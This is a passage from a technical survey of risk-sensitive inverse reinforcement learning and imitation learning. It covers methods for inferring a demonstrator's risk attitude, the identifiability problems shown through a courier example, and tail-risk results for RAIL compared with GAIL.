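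If each z(j, h) is the product of v(j) and c(h), adding z(j, h) over all features gives v(j), and adding it over all outcomes gives c(h). But the linear programme doesn't require z to have this form. With two outcomes and two features, for example, z could be 0.5 for delay in a clear run, 0.5 for damage in a collision, and 0 for the other two pairs. The sums would then make both outcomes equally likely and both features equally important, but multiplying them back together would give 0.25 for every pair, which doesn't match the original z. This extra freedom makes the approximation looser, which adds to the inferred caution.

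As practical checks, weight estimates from different corners of the inferred set should agree closely, and the table of z values at each corner should be close to a true table of products. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the correct ones.

### Planning for several steps

A driver following another car makes a series of related decisions. Majumdar and co-authors split each period into a "prepare" phase, before the driver knows what the other car will do, and a "react" phase afterwards. A driver prepares by moving to a position from which they could handle any likely manoeuvre by the other car.

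The recording shows only the driver's reaction to the manoeuvre that happened. The half-space method also requires the costs of the manoeuvres that did not happen, which depend on how the driver would have reacted to them. The 2017 version models one manoeuvre ahead and estimates these missing reactions. With several manoeuvres ahead, each missing reaction involves a further planning problem, and the inference becomes a non-convex problem that Singh and colleagues regard as intractable.

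They therefore switch to maximum likelihood. The envelope becomes a shape with a fixed number of flat sides. The designer chooses the directions of the sides in advance, and the learner adjusts their positions. The driver applies the risk measure step by step, as described in the previous section, and picks each manoeuvre from a finite list using the softmax model, with the risk score replacing the expected cost. The learner then looks for the side positions and cost weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

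Unlike the half-space method, the softmax method tolerates mistakes by the demonstrator, but it lacks the convergence theorem and the guarantee that the inferred envelope contains the true one. All the results from human drivers come from the softmax method, so the claim that inferred drivers are never less cautious than real ones does not apply to those results.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic leader

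In the simulated driving game, Singh and colleagues gave the ten participants a steering wheel and pedals and asked them to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data. The test minute gave 51 segments of 1.5 seconds.

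The learner modelled each driver using six cost features, including the gap to the leader, relative speed and jerkiness, and an envelope that set upper and lower limits on the probability of each manoeuvre. For comparison, a risk-neutral version used the same features with the true probabilities. Both versions looked two manoeuvres ahead.

Modelling risk improved the prediction of following distance for all ten drivers, by between 2.6% and 22.0%, averaging 10.6%. The largest gain was for a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back. In this driver's inferred envelope, the probability of the leader braking ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, compared with a true probability of 0.3. The smallest gain was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and whose envelope showed little distortion. This pattern is expected because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive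 one.

The improvement was also greatest when the cars were close together, where accurate prediction matters most. When the cautious driver came within four car lengths of the leader, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model gave higher probability to paths that closed the gap further. The risk-neutral model did noticeably better in four segments, most of them with the cars five or six lengths apart. Singh and colleagues attribute the risk-sensitive model's errors there to slight overfitting and suggest that more training data would help.

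They also argue that changing the cost weights can't replace a risk measure, because the inferred weights for the cautious driver were extremely similar in the two models. The weights on falling behind, relative speed and jerkiness were close, but the weight on getting too close to the leader was 0.092 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.047 in the risk-neutral one, so part of the extra caution may come from the costs.

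Another driver repeatedly braked in advance, even though the inferred envelope gave braking by the leader a very low probability and acceleration a wide range of probabilities. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about acceleration, but someone who expects the car ahead to speed up has little reason to slow down. Predictions for this driver improved by 13.3%, so the envelope captured something useful, but it is less clear whether that was an attitude to risk.

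The study provides good evidence that the added flexibility improves predictions, because the test data were separate from the training data. It is weaker evidence that the envelopes measure attitudes to risk, because the researchers didn't measure those attitudes independently, for example with a set of gambles. They also didn't tell participants the odds, so the cautious driver may have believed that the leader braked often. A risk-neutral model with adjustable probabilities would have been a useful third comparison.

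### Choosing what to observe

Many demonstrations add no information because the half-space they yield excludes only distributions that earlier demonstrations already ruled out. In the 2017 driving experiment, one participant's inferred envelope still covered almost every possible distribution. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the robot often causes the disturbances the person responds to, so it can choose ones that are likely to be informative.

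The orientation of a half-space's boundary depends only on the costs of the observed action, so the robot can predict it without solving the linear programme. For each manoeuvre it could make next, the robot simulates a range of human responses and finds the boundary orientations they would produce. It compares these with the orientations of the half-spaces that have already reduced the envelope, then picks a manoeuvre at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the expected novelty of the orientations.

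Chen and colleagues ran the original and active versions 30 times each on six randomly generated problems. The active version converged faster and varied less between runs. Their test with human drivers is less conclusive. Repeated sessions are hard to compare because people change how they drive with practice, so each participant drove only one. The researchers checked afterwards which moments had been informative. At the most informative moment for one risk-seeking driver, the scheme would have chosen acceleration with probability 0.42, keeping speed with 0.38 and braking with 0.20. The researchers count this as support, but acceleration was only slightly more likely than keeping speed.

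Their method inherits the assumption that the envelope stays fixed, but they acknowledge that people reassess risk based on what they see. This is a particular problem for active learning, because a robot that brakes more often to learn about a driver also gives the driver reason to expect more braking.

### Fitting a value function instead

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe risk attitudes with a few parameters. They borrow from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and losses usually count for more. In their experiments, a gain is an outcome better than the action's own score and a loss is one that is worse. For a single decision with a random cost Z, the score s solves

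E[v(s − Z)] = 0,

where v(y) = k₊y^ζ₊ for gains and v(y) = −k₋(−y)^ζ₋ for losses. The ratio of k₋ to k₊ sets how much more losses count, and the exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ control how their weight changes with size.

If both exponents are 1, the courier's shortcut scores 10, the same as the main road, when losses count 2.28 times as much as gains. The courier takes the main road if the ratio is higher and the shortcut if it is lower. At a ratio of 1, the shortcut's score is its mean, 6.8. With other exponents, the courier's caution can change with the size of the stakes, which cannot happen under a coherent risk measure.

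The learner takes the rewards as known and starts with a guess at the parameters. It computes the value of every action in every state under that guess, then uses a softmax to turn those values into action probabilities. To improve the guess, it needs the derivative of the values with respect to each parameter. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this derivative exists almost everywhere and solves an equation much like the one for the values. The learner can therefore find both by repeated substitution and move the parameters in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. The fit can settle on a poor local optimum, so Ratliff and Mazumdar start from five random guesses and keep the best result.

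One test used simulated agents in a grid with rewarding and penalised squares. After 1,000 recorded runs, the learned and true policies differed in their action probabilities by less than 0.05 on average (in total variation distance, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). A harder test measured the effect of assuming the wrong family of value functions. From 10,000 runs by a prospect-theory agent, a learner that assumed the right family reached an average distance of 0.015, compared with 0.054 for one that assumed an exponential function. Both still identified the agent's most likely path. A third test used real fares and travel times from ride-sharing in Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated, so none of these tests shows that the learned parameters describe people.

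The value function is easier to interpret than an envelope with many sides, but it can only represent attitudes within the family the designer chose. Singh and colleagues note that the method also requires a lot of computation, because each parameter adjustment requires solving the planning problem again.

Some recent methods address risk but do not infer the demonstrator's attitude to it. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random and infer its whole distribution from demonstrations, which can distinguish two rewards with the same mean but different tails. The designer fixes the risk measure, which in most of their experiments is CVaR with a parameter of 0.05. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) uses videos of people to map danger from the areas they avoid and the detours they take. A robot could learn from such a map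 that people keep away from a stove, but not how much farther a particular person would walk to avoid it.

### Attitudes that depend on past results

People's willingness to take risks also depends on how well they have done so far. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) give the example of someone choosing between a guaranteed €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble after winning €1,000. The step-by-step coherent model can't represent this, because money already won adds the same amount to every option and cancels out. Ratliff and Mazumdar's agents also ignore past winnings.

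Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the demonstrator maximises the expected utility of the total reward. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at various points in a five-step game with monetary rewards, given their position and winnings so far. Ten gave answers that depended on their winnings. The sample was small, and varying the winnings in the questions may have prompted people to consider them, but the result gives some reason to doubt models in which choices don't depend on past rewards.

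Their algorithms take the reward function as known and learn only the utility. One of them, CATY-UL, tests a proposed utility function. It computes the best achievable expected utility, subtracts what the demonstrator achieved, and accepts the function if the difference, added up over all the environments observed, is small. The other, TRACTOR-UL, searches for an acceptable function by repeating three steps:

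1. Find the best policy for the current utility function.
2. Compare the distribution of total rewards under that policy with the demonstrator's.
3. Raise the utility of totals that the demonstrator reaches more often and lower the utility of those reached less often, while keeping the function increasing and not too steep.

With enough data, CATY-UL is guaranteed to classify utility functions correctly unless they are close to the threshold, and TRACTOR-UL is guaranteed to find one under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. But many functions may meet this condition. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly and still have entirely different optimal policies once the rewards or the dynamics change. Imitation can also fail in the original environment, because a policy that is almost optimal under one function can be far from optimal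 under the other.

A single observation, such as the courier's choice of the main road, reveals little about a demonstrator's attitude to risk. If we set the disutility of a cost of 4 to 0 and that of a cost of 60 to 1, the choice implies only that the disutility of 10 is at most 0.05. The learner still can't infer whether the courier would accept a certain cost of 20 to avoid a gamble with a 20% chance of a collision, because that depends on whether the disutility of 20 is below 0.2.

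Observing the same person in several environments helps identify their risk measure. Lazzati and Metelli show that a learner can determine the utility function uniquely if it knows all the best deterministic policies for every possible reward function and set of dynamics. No real learner will have that much information, so the choice of environments matters. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) models the demonstrator with CVaR and designs new environments that narrow down the parameters. If a courier who minimises CVaR takes the main road at its usual cost, the learner can conclude that the share of worst outcomes the courier averages over is below the 47% found earlier. If roadworks raised the main road's cost to 18 and the courier switched to the shortcut, that share would have to be at least 20%. Both conclusions assume that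 the courier believes the chance of a collision is 5%.

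## Why the same behaviour fits different risk attitudes

If a collision costs 60 and happens on 5% of trips by the shortcut, a courier who always takes the main road gives up 3.2 per trip on average. Risk aversion would explain this choice, but so would a very high private cost of collisions, a mistaken belief about how often they happen, or a rule against the shortcut. All four explanations predict the same recordings, so if a learner picks the wrong one, the error may not show until the roads change.

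### Four couriers on the main road

Each explanation has a threshold at which the main road becomes the better choice:

- A tail-averse courier minimises the mean cost plus λ times the CVaR at the worst 10%. The main road scores 10 + 10λ and the shortcut 6.8 + 32λ, so the main road wins if λ is above 3.2/22, or about 0.145.
- A damage-averse courier cares only about the mean but counts a collision as a cost of C. The shortcut averages 3.8 + 0.05C, which exceeds 10 if C is above 124.
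- A pessimistic courier also cares only about the mean, and counts a collision as 60, but believes that its probability is q. The shortcut then seems to average 4 + 56q, which exceeds 10 if q is above 6/56, or about 0.107.
- A rule-bound courier would prefer the shortcut but obeys a rule against it, perhaps one set by an employer. No arithmetic is needed, because the rule applies whatever the costs are.

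Suppose λ is 0.2, C is 144 and q is 0.125. The tail-averse courier gives the shortcut a score of 6.8 + 0.2 × 32 = 13.2. A certain cost of z scores 1.2z, so this courier finds the shortcut exactly as bad as a certain cost of 11. The other two calculations also give 11 (3.8 + 0.05 × 144 and 4 + 56 × 0.125). The three couriers therefore agree on both which road to take and how bad the shortcut is. If couriers err more often when two options are close, all three would err equally often, so their mistakes would not distinguish them either.

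### Situations that separate them

Some cost changes do not reveal the couriers' risk attitudes. If every cost doubles, all four couriers stay on the main road. If only the main road's cost rises, the first three all switch to the shortcut once that cost exceeds 11, while the rule-bound courier stays.

Changing the true chance of a collision, p, can distinguish the two couriers only if p rises above 10%. Up to that point, the tail-averse courier finds the shortcut as bad as a certain cost of 4 + 140p, which is also the damage-averse courier's average cost, so they agree about whether to take it. Above 10%, their valuations differ because collisions fill the whole of the worst tenth and its average can't rise above 60. Suppose that ice raises the chance to 20% and a traffic jam raises the main road's cost to 25. The tail-averse courier finds the shortcut as bad as a certain cost of 22.7 and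 takes it, but the damage-averse courier expects it to cost 32 and stays on the main road.

A riskless choice also separates these two. Suppose a delivery requires either squeezing through a gate, which is certain to do as much damage as a collision, or taking a detour that costs 100. The damage-averse courier takes the detour and the tail-averse courier accepts the damage. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that, for couriers who maximise expected utility, the utility function has no effect on which policy is best if nothing is left to chance. Riskless choices therefore reveal such couriers' costs whatever their risk attitudes.

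The pessimistic courier is hard to tell from the tail-averse one for a different reason. At a true collision chance of 5%, the tail-averse courier weighs the two outcomes as if the chance were 12.5%, which is what the pessimist believes. Changing the costs cannot distinguish them as long as a collision remains the worse outcome. Giving them reliable accident records can, because the pessimist would then switch to the shortcut. A side bet that costs 1 and pays 10 if another van collides on the shortcut that day would also distinguish them. The pessimist expects to gain 0.25 and accepts, while a courier who knows the odds expects to lose 0.5.

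The table assumes that the couriers believe any accident records they see, and that the rule-bound courier is otherwise risk-neutral and counts a collision as 60.

| Situation | Tail-averse | Damage-averse | Pessimistic | Rule-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original roads | Main road | Main road | Main road | Main road |
| Every cost doubles | Main road | Main road | Main road | Main road |
| Main road costs 12 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut | Main road |
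| Shortcut is safe and always costs 4 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut | Main road |
| Records show a 5% chance of collision | Main road | Main road | Shortcut | Main road |
| Records show 20%, and main road costs 25 | Shortcut | Main road | Shortcut | Main road |
| Certain damage, or a detour costing 100 | Damage | Detour | Damage | Damage |

No single row separates all four couriers, but the safe shortcut and the two rows with accident records together do. The safe shortcut works as a test only if the rule forbids that particular road. A rule against any road with a collision chance above 1% would allow a safe shortcut, so a learner would also need to test a road with a small remaining risk.

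### What theory says about identification

The ambiguity exists even when the demonstrator is risk-neutral and knows the odds. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new cost function

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The extra terms cancel along any run, apart from a constant, so c and c′ lead to the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data removes this ambiguity without further assumptions.

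Setting h to 4 after a clear run, 144 after a collision and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, gives the damage-averse courier a new cost function. It assigns a cost of 11 to choosing the shortcut and none to what happens on it. This function fits the courier's behaviour perfectly while collisions happen on 5% of trips. When ice raises the chance of a collision to 20%, the function still assigns 11 to the shortcut, although the courier's true expected cost is now 32. If a traffic jam has also raised the main road's cost to 25, a learner using this function would take the icy shortcut.

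*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 22 unknowns in a problem with three states and two actions in each, made up of the rewards, the demonstrator's beliefs about what each action leads to, and the discount factor. Behaviour provides only three independent choice probabilities from which to infer them. Researchers usually remove many of these unknowns by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, which the survey calls a strong assumption. IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, make the same assumption implicitly.

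If the reward is known, it's sometimes possible to infer beliefs instead. The survey's example is professional tennis, where a server plausibly wants only to win the game, so the choice of where to serve reveals how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. Tennis is an unusually easy case because a game ends in either a win or a loss, so a server who cares only about the result should maximise the chance of winning whatever their attitude to risk. The courier's problem has intermediate costs, so different combinations of risk attitude and beliefs can explain the same behaviour.

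Observing the demonstrator in more than one environment helps identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments. If the choice is unrestricted, a small number removes all ambiguity except the units of the reward, which can never be determined from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for demonstrators who choose by a softmax rule, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who share a reward, including two experts in the same environment who differ only in how heavily they discount the future.

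These results all concern demonstrators who maximise expected reward under the true odds. If a learner wrongly assumes this of a demonstrator, observing more environments may not expose the error. A learner could observe the tail-averse courier when collisions happen on 1% of trips and again when they happen on 5%. If the learner assumes risk neutrality, a collision penalty of 144 fits both sets of recordings exactly, whatever the penalty for taking the main road, so the recordings provide no evidence of the error.

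Results on risk attitudes usually make the opposite simplification and take the reward as known. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, assume a known reward when they prove that behaviour in enough environments determines the utility function. They describe learning the reward and the utility together as the most interesting version of the problem, because it assumes the least, and leave it for future work. The same difficulty arises in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the limits a demonstrator obeys. It typically takes the reward as given, and many different limits can still fit the same behaviour.

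### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the learner takes over the deliveries and decides that the courier was pessimistic. It will then use the true odds and take the shortcut immediately. If the courier was pessimistic, this is an improvement of 3.2 per trip. If the courier was damage-averse, it raises the average cost, as the courier measures it, from 10 to 11. If the courier was following a rule, perhaps because the shortcut passes a school, the learner breaks that rule.

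The opposite error is to treat a pessimist as damage-averse. The learner gives up 3.2 per trip to avoid a danger that the courier only imagined, and keeps doing so no matter how accurate its own information about collisions becomes.

These mistakes can stay hidden while the learner operates in familiar conditions. The survey gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose designers infer a reward from city driving without separating the drivers' preferences from how city traffic behaves. The vehicle may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently.

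The survey also points out that a learner can make some predictions without resolving the ambiguity. In the courier example, a learner that has ruled out a rule against the shortcut can predict how the courier will respond to a toll on the main road, because the other three couriers all switch at the same price, but it can't predict how the courier will respond to ice. Whether a wrong guess matters therefore depends on which of these changes the learner will encounter.

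### Asking the courier to choose

A learner that can ask questions can create informative situations instead of waiting for the weather to produce them. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal try to identify the cost function and the risk measure together by designing the choices a person faces. The risk measures are spectral (mixtures of CVaR). The tail-averse courier's risk measure is one of these, with a weight of 5/6 on the mean and 1/6 on the CVaR at the worst 10%.

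Cheng and colleagues assume that the true cost function and risk measure are one of a finite list of candidate pairs. They prove that any two candidates predict different decisions for at least one choice, provided there are at least three different cost levels. If two shortcuts each cost either 4 or 60, anyone who prefers lower costs picks the one less likely to cost 60, so we can't infer their attitude to risk from that choice. Including a road that always costs 10 avoids this problem by adding a third cost level.

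The learner scores each candidate by regret, which is how much worse the person's answer would be than the best answer if that candidate were correct. A candidate's probability falls exponentially with its total regret. To choose the next question, the learner takes two candidates and looks for a choice where each one's preferred answer would have high regret if the other were correct. It measures this by multiplying the two regrets. To separate a risk-neutral courier, who values the shortcut at 6.8, from the tail-averse one, who values it at 11, the best question of this type sets the main road's value at 8.9. Each courier would then regret the other's answer by 2.1.

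In simulations with 36 candidates, randomly chosen questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, while designed questions needed far fewer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a real client won't answer hundreds of questions. Penalising regret more heavily lets the learner become confident sooner, but makes it more likely to settle on the wrong candidate. Cheng and colleagues also prove that when the costs are known, a single question could identify the risk measure if it offered enough options. Their construction uses one option per candidate, so 36 candidates would require a menu of 36 gambles involving 73 different costs, which few people could answer reliably.

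Their theory assumes that the person always gives the best answer. In their July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues drop this assumption and cover a wider class of risk measures, including VaR and measures of spread. They take the costs as known and infer only the distortion function, which determines how much weight a person gives to each part of the range of outcomes. The method repeats four steps:

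1. Find the two candidate functions that currently have the highest probabilities. Occasionally, with probability ε, pick two candidates at random instead.
2. From a pool of questions, select the pair of gambles that best separates those two candidates, using the same product of regrets.
3. Ask the person which gamble they prefer.
4. Multiply the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 1/(1 + e^−κ) and that of every candidate that disagrees by 1/(1 + e^κ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

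The number κ sets how much weight the learner gives a single answer. Liu and colleagues suggest about 0.2, which amounts to assuming that people choose the gamble they prefer 55% of the time. One wrong answer then has little effect, whereas in the half-space method it can permanently rule out the correct candidate. But learning is slower. If two candidates start out equally likely, raising the odds between them to 99 to 1 takes 23 more answers in favour of one than in favour of the other. A courier who answers correctly 90% of the time would need to answer about 29 questions that separate the two, and one who is right 60% of the time about 115. This is consistent with the simulations, in which about 100 rounds were enough for a preliminary identification even when the simulated person was right only 60% of the time.

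### How far the convergence guarantee goes

Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast. With L candidates and m questions, the probability left on all the wrong candidates is at most

(L − 1) exp(−cm + 2κ√(2m a(m))), where c = (2P − 1)κ × 2ε / (L(L − 1)).

Here P is the lowest probability with which the person gives their preferred answer, and a(m) grows only logarithmically with m. The bound holds for all m simultaneously, at any confidence level below 100% that the designer chooses when setting a(m).

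The result requires that the true function be on the list and that P be above one half on every question. No candidate may rank the two gambles in any question equally. For each pair of candidates, the pool must contain a question that separates them, which is impossible if one function is a multiple of the other.

The constant c can be extremely small. With the experiments' settings of 19 candidates and ε = 0.01, and a person who is right 90% of the time, the bound at 95% confidence stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the learner has asked about 200 billion questions. This is because the proof counts only questions from the random step that target the relevant pair, which come up about once in 17,000 rounds. The theorem shows that the method eventually succeeds, but the evidence for interviews of a realistic length comes from simulations, in which all the simulated people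 followed models of choice that the researchers had specified.

Similar candidates are hard to separate under any schedule of questions. Liu and colleagues prove that the product of regrets is at most proportional to the square of the distance between two distortion functions, so halving the distance cuts the limit to a quarter. For example, a courier with λ = 0.2 values the shortcut at 11, and one with λ = 0.25 values it at 11.84. A question can help the learner tell them apart only if the main road's value lies between these figures. At the midpoint, the couriers prefer different roads, each by only 0.42. Under the softmax model with β = 0.5, each would choose the preferred road just 55% of the time, and the learner would need more than 200 such questions to reach odds of 99 to 1. Larger stakes would widen the gap, but only if the courier's attitude to risk stays the same as the sums grow.

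Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a list of well-separated candidates, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers. But a coarse list makes it more likely that a person's true risk function falls between two entries. When they simulated people whose true function was missing from the list, the learner still became almost certain of a similar one, since a probability close to 1 shows only that one candidate fits better than the others on the list. In one case, a person who used CVaR at the worst 5% was classified as using the worst 10%. The two functions are similar, but the first scores the courier's shortcut at 60 and the second at 32, where lower is better. If the main road scored 40 under both, the learner would take the shortcut and the person would not.

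### Whether answers predict behaviour

People may choose differently between written gambles than between roads, and the pessimistic courier shows how this can happen without inconsistency. Both questioning methods state the odds. When told that the chance of a collision is 5%, the courier chooses as a risk-neutral person would, and the learner correctly infers risk neutrality. But its prediction that the courier will take the shortcut to work is wrong, because on the road the courier acts on a chance of 12.5%.

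Psychologists have found a related gap for rare events. In a 2004 study, Ralph Hertwig and co-authors gave some people written odds and let others learn the same odds by sampling outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as if they overweighted rare events relative to their probability, while those who sampled chose as if they underweighted them, partly because small samples often miss rare events. A courier could therefore sound more cautious in an interview than they are on a familiar road.

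Renato Frey and co-authors gave 39 measures of risk-taking to about 1,500 adults and reported in 2017 that behavioural tasks, including choices between lotteries, correlated only weakly with each other and with what people said about their own risk-taking. The format of these tasks may be part of the reason. In a sample question from Liu and colleagues, the reader has to compare two portfolios, each described by eleven possible losses. Liu and colleagues mention fatigue and limited self-knowledge as sources of error, but their method treats errors as noise that more questions will average out. It does not correct for a person who answers consistently in the interview and acts differently at work.

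There is also evidence that asking people about their risk attitudes works. In 2011, Thomas Dohmen and co-authors reported that Germans who described themselves as more willing to take risks also took more risk in a lottery for real money. In a survey of about 22,000 people, answers to the same question predicted smoking, self-employment and holding shares. Questions about a specific area of life predicted behaviour in that area better than the general question did, which suggests asking couriers about risk on the road rather than in investing. However, these are correlations across large groups, and a learner that drives for one courier needs an accurate estimate of that courier's risk attitude.

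Observed behaviour has also been used to make successful predictions. The survey of discrete choice cites field experiments in which models fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave. A learner can combine both kinds of evidence by using the interview to rule out some explanations and then checking the rest against recorded trips. The most useful questions for the courier may not involve gambles. Asking how often vans collide on the shortcut tests whether the courier is pessimistic, and asking whether the courier would use the shortcut if vans never collided there tests whether the courier is following a rule.

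## Imitating policies with heavier tails than their demonstrators

A learner that has inferred the courier's wishes correctly may still drive less reliably than the courier. Suppose the courier takes the main road, and each trip involves 100 steering decisions. The learner copies each decision correctly with probability 0.9999. A mistake takes the van somewhere the recordings never covered, and the learner crashes, at a cost of 60 for the trip. This happens on about one trip in 100. If the learner also drives slightly faster than the courier, so that a clean trip costs 9.5 instead of 10, its average cost matches the courier's 10. But its worst tenth of trips averages 14.5, compared with 10 for the courier.

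### From small errors to rare disasters

One steering mistake becomes a crash here because errors compound and a careful courier's recordings don't show how to recover. Earlier theory showed that when actions are discrete, the harm from such errors grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. The harm can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that even in some systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, a smooth, deterministic learner's error when it acts is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the demonstrations.

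The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that the learner has too little data to tell apart. A policy that does nothing would keep either system stable but imitate poorly. A policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two, and its small errors then grow. The problem shrinks if the demonstrations are spread out enough, or if the learner commits to several actions at a time or uses a more complex form of randomness. The theorem concerns average error in specially constructed systems, so it explains how a small error can become a disaster but not how often this happens in practice.

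More data does not always help. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained behavioural clones on simulated walking tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The clones' error in predicting single actions fell smoothly during training, but their total reward varied widely, sometimes between one update and the next. These swings persisted even when every update used fresh demonstrations, but averaging the network's weights over many updates greatly reduced them. An engineer who chose a policy by its prediction error alone could easily deploy a bad one, so Gao and colleagues recommend testing policies on complete tasks.

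Another remedy is to collect the missing demonstrations, which takes more of the demonstrator's time. In DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls a standard method, the learner acts, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data. In *RaC* (2025), people intervene while a robot works and record both how to recover from trouble and how to correct the action. The resulting policies could retry after a failure.

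GAIL learns from a fixed set of demonstrations but also runs its policy in the environment, so its training data can include the policy's own failures. Rare failures have little influence on training, however. In several standard walking tasks, a fall ends the run. If 1% of runs end in a fall after 100 steps and the rest last 1,000, the failed runs supply only about 0.1% of the policy's state-action pairs used to train the classifier.

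### Adding a tail term to GAIL

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, made the first direct attempt to reduce these failures. Their method, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL), adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective. The policy minimises, and the classifier D maximises,

−H(π) + E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))] + λ { v + E[max(R − v, 0)] / α }.

The first three terms come from GAIL, where H(π) rewards randomness in the policy. The last term is λ times Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. R is the total cost the classifier assigns to a run, which is the discounted sum of log D or of another function that increases with D.

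R measures how unlike the demonstrator's behaviour a run looks, not the demonstrator's cost, which the learner doesn't know. If the courier never leaves the lane, a run in which the van leaves it scores badly whether the van hits a wall or rolls harmlessly onto grass. RAIL therefore reduces the tail of the true cost only to the extent that costly runs also look unusual.

One training iteration has five steps, given here for the worst 10%:

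1. Run the current policy several times and record the states and actions.
2. Compute R for each run and estimate the tail term from these scores.
3. Update the classifier as in GAIL, while also raising the scores of runs already above v.
4. Update the policy to lower its average classifier cost, as in GAIL, and to make runs above v less likely. Each of these runs counts in proportion to its excess. A limit on the size of the update keeps the new policy close to the old one.
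5. Update v. The slope of the objective in v is 1 minus the share of runs at or above v divided by 0.1. If 16% of runs are above v, the slope is −0.6 and v rises. It settles when the share is 10%.

The last step may be too slow. Santara and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so with one update per iteration v can fall by at most 5 in 500 iterations. The tail term has no effect on the policy while v is above every run's score. If v is below every score, all runs count as part of the tail, and the term only puts more weight on the average.

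### Results on five simulated tasks

Santara and colleagues compared RAIL with GAIL on five control tasks, using the same demonstrator policies, numbers of demonstrations and training lengths as Ho and Ermon. They chose λ separately for each task, from 0.25 to 0.75. The table shows the average cost of the worst 10% of 50 runs under the task's true cost function. Most figures are negative because the costs are rewards with the sign reversed.

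| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm) | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper (one leg) | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker (two legs) | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on every task, and its average cost fell almost as fast as GAIL's during training, or sometimes faster. On Humanoid, the hardest task, RAIL eliminated GAIL's large shortfall relative to the demonstrator.

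The other tasks support this account less clearly. On Walker, GAIL already had a better tail than the demonstrator, so RAIL had no shortfall to remove. On Reacher and HalfCheetah, RAIL closed 56% and 64% of the gap but remained worse than the demonstrator. GAIL's costs on Reacher had no heavy tail, and Santara and colleagues explain RAIL's gain there by noting that reducing the CVaR of a normal distribution also reduces its mean and spread. The gain on Reacher is useful, but it is not evidence that RAIL prevents rare disasters.

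### Five runs in the worst tenth

On Humanoid, RAIL beats the demonstrator by 49, but the worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs. If a full run has a cost of about −9,800 and an early fall has a cost of about −1,000, one extra fall among those five would change their average by 1,760. The comparison with the demonstrator is therefore close to a tie. The gap of more than 3,000 between RAIL and GAIL is harder to attribute to luck in the test runs, but it could still reflect luck in training, since the table doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

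The problem is large for the courier's shortcut, whose true CVaR at the worst 10% is 32. In a test of 50 trips, the estimate is 4 with no collisions and rises by 11.2 with each collision, reaching its maximum of 60 at five. There is an 8% chance of seeing no collisions and a 10% chance of seeing five or more. Two learners that both take the shortcut have the same risk, but their estimates would differ by at least 22 nearly half the time.

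The standard error of the estimate is about 17, ten times that of the mean cost from the same trips. Reducing it to 10% of the true value would take about 1,450 trips. The factor of ten is 1/α. According to *BCPPO* (2026), the gradients used to reduce CVaR during training can become noisier by the same factor.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use extreme value theory to estimate the far tail of the cost distribution from a few bad runs. They fit a curve to the costs above a threshold and extrapolate from it. They tested the method on a financial hedging problem with rare market shocks. The method assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the observed costs, so it would not reveal a kind of accident absent from the sample.

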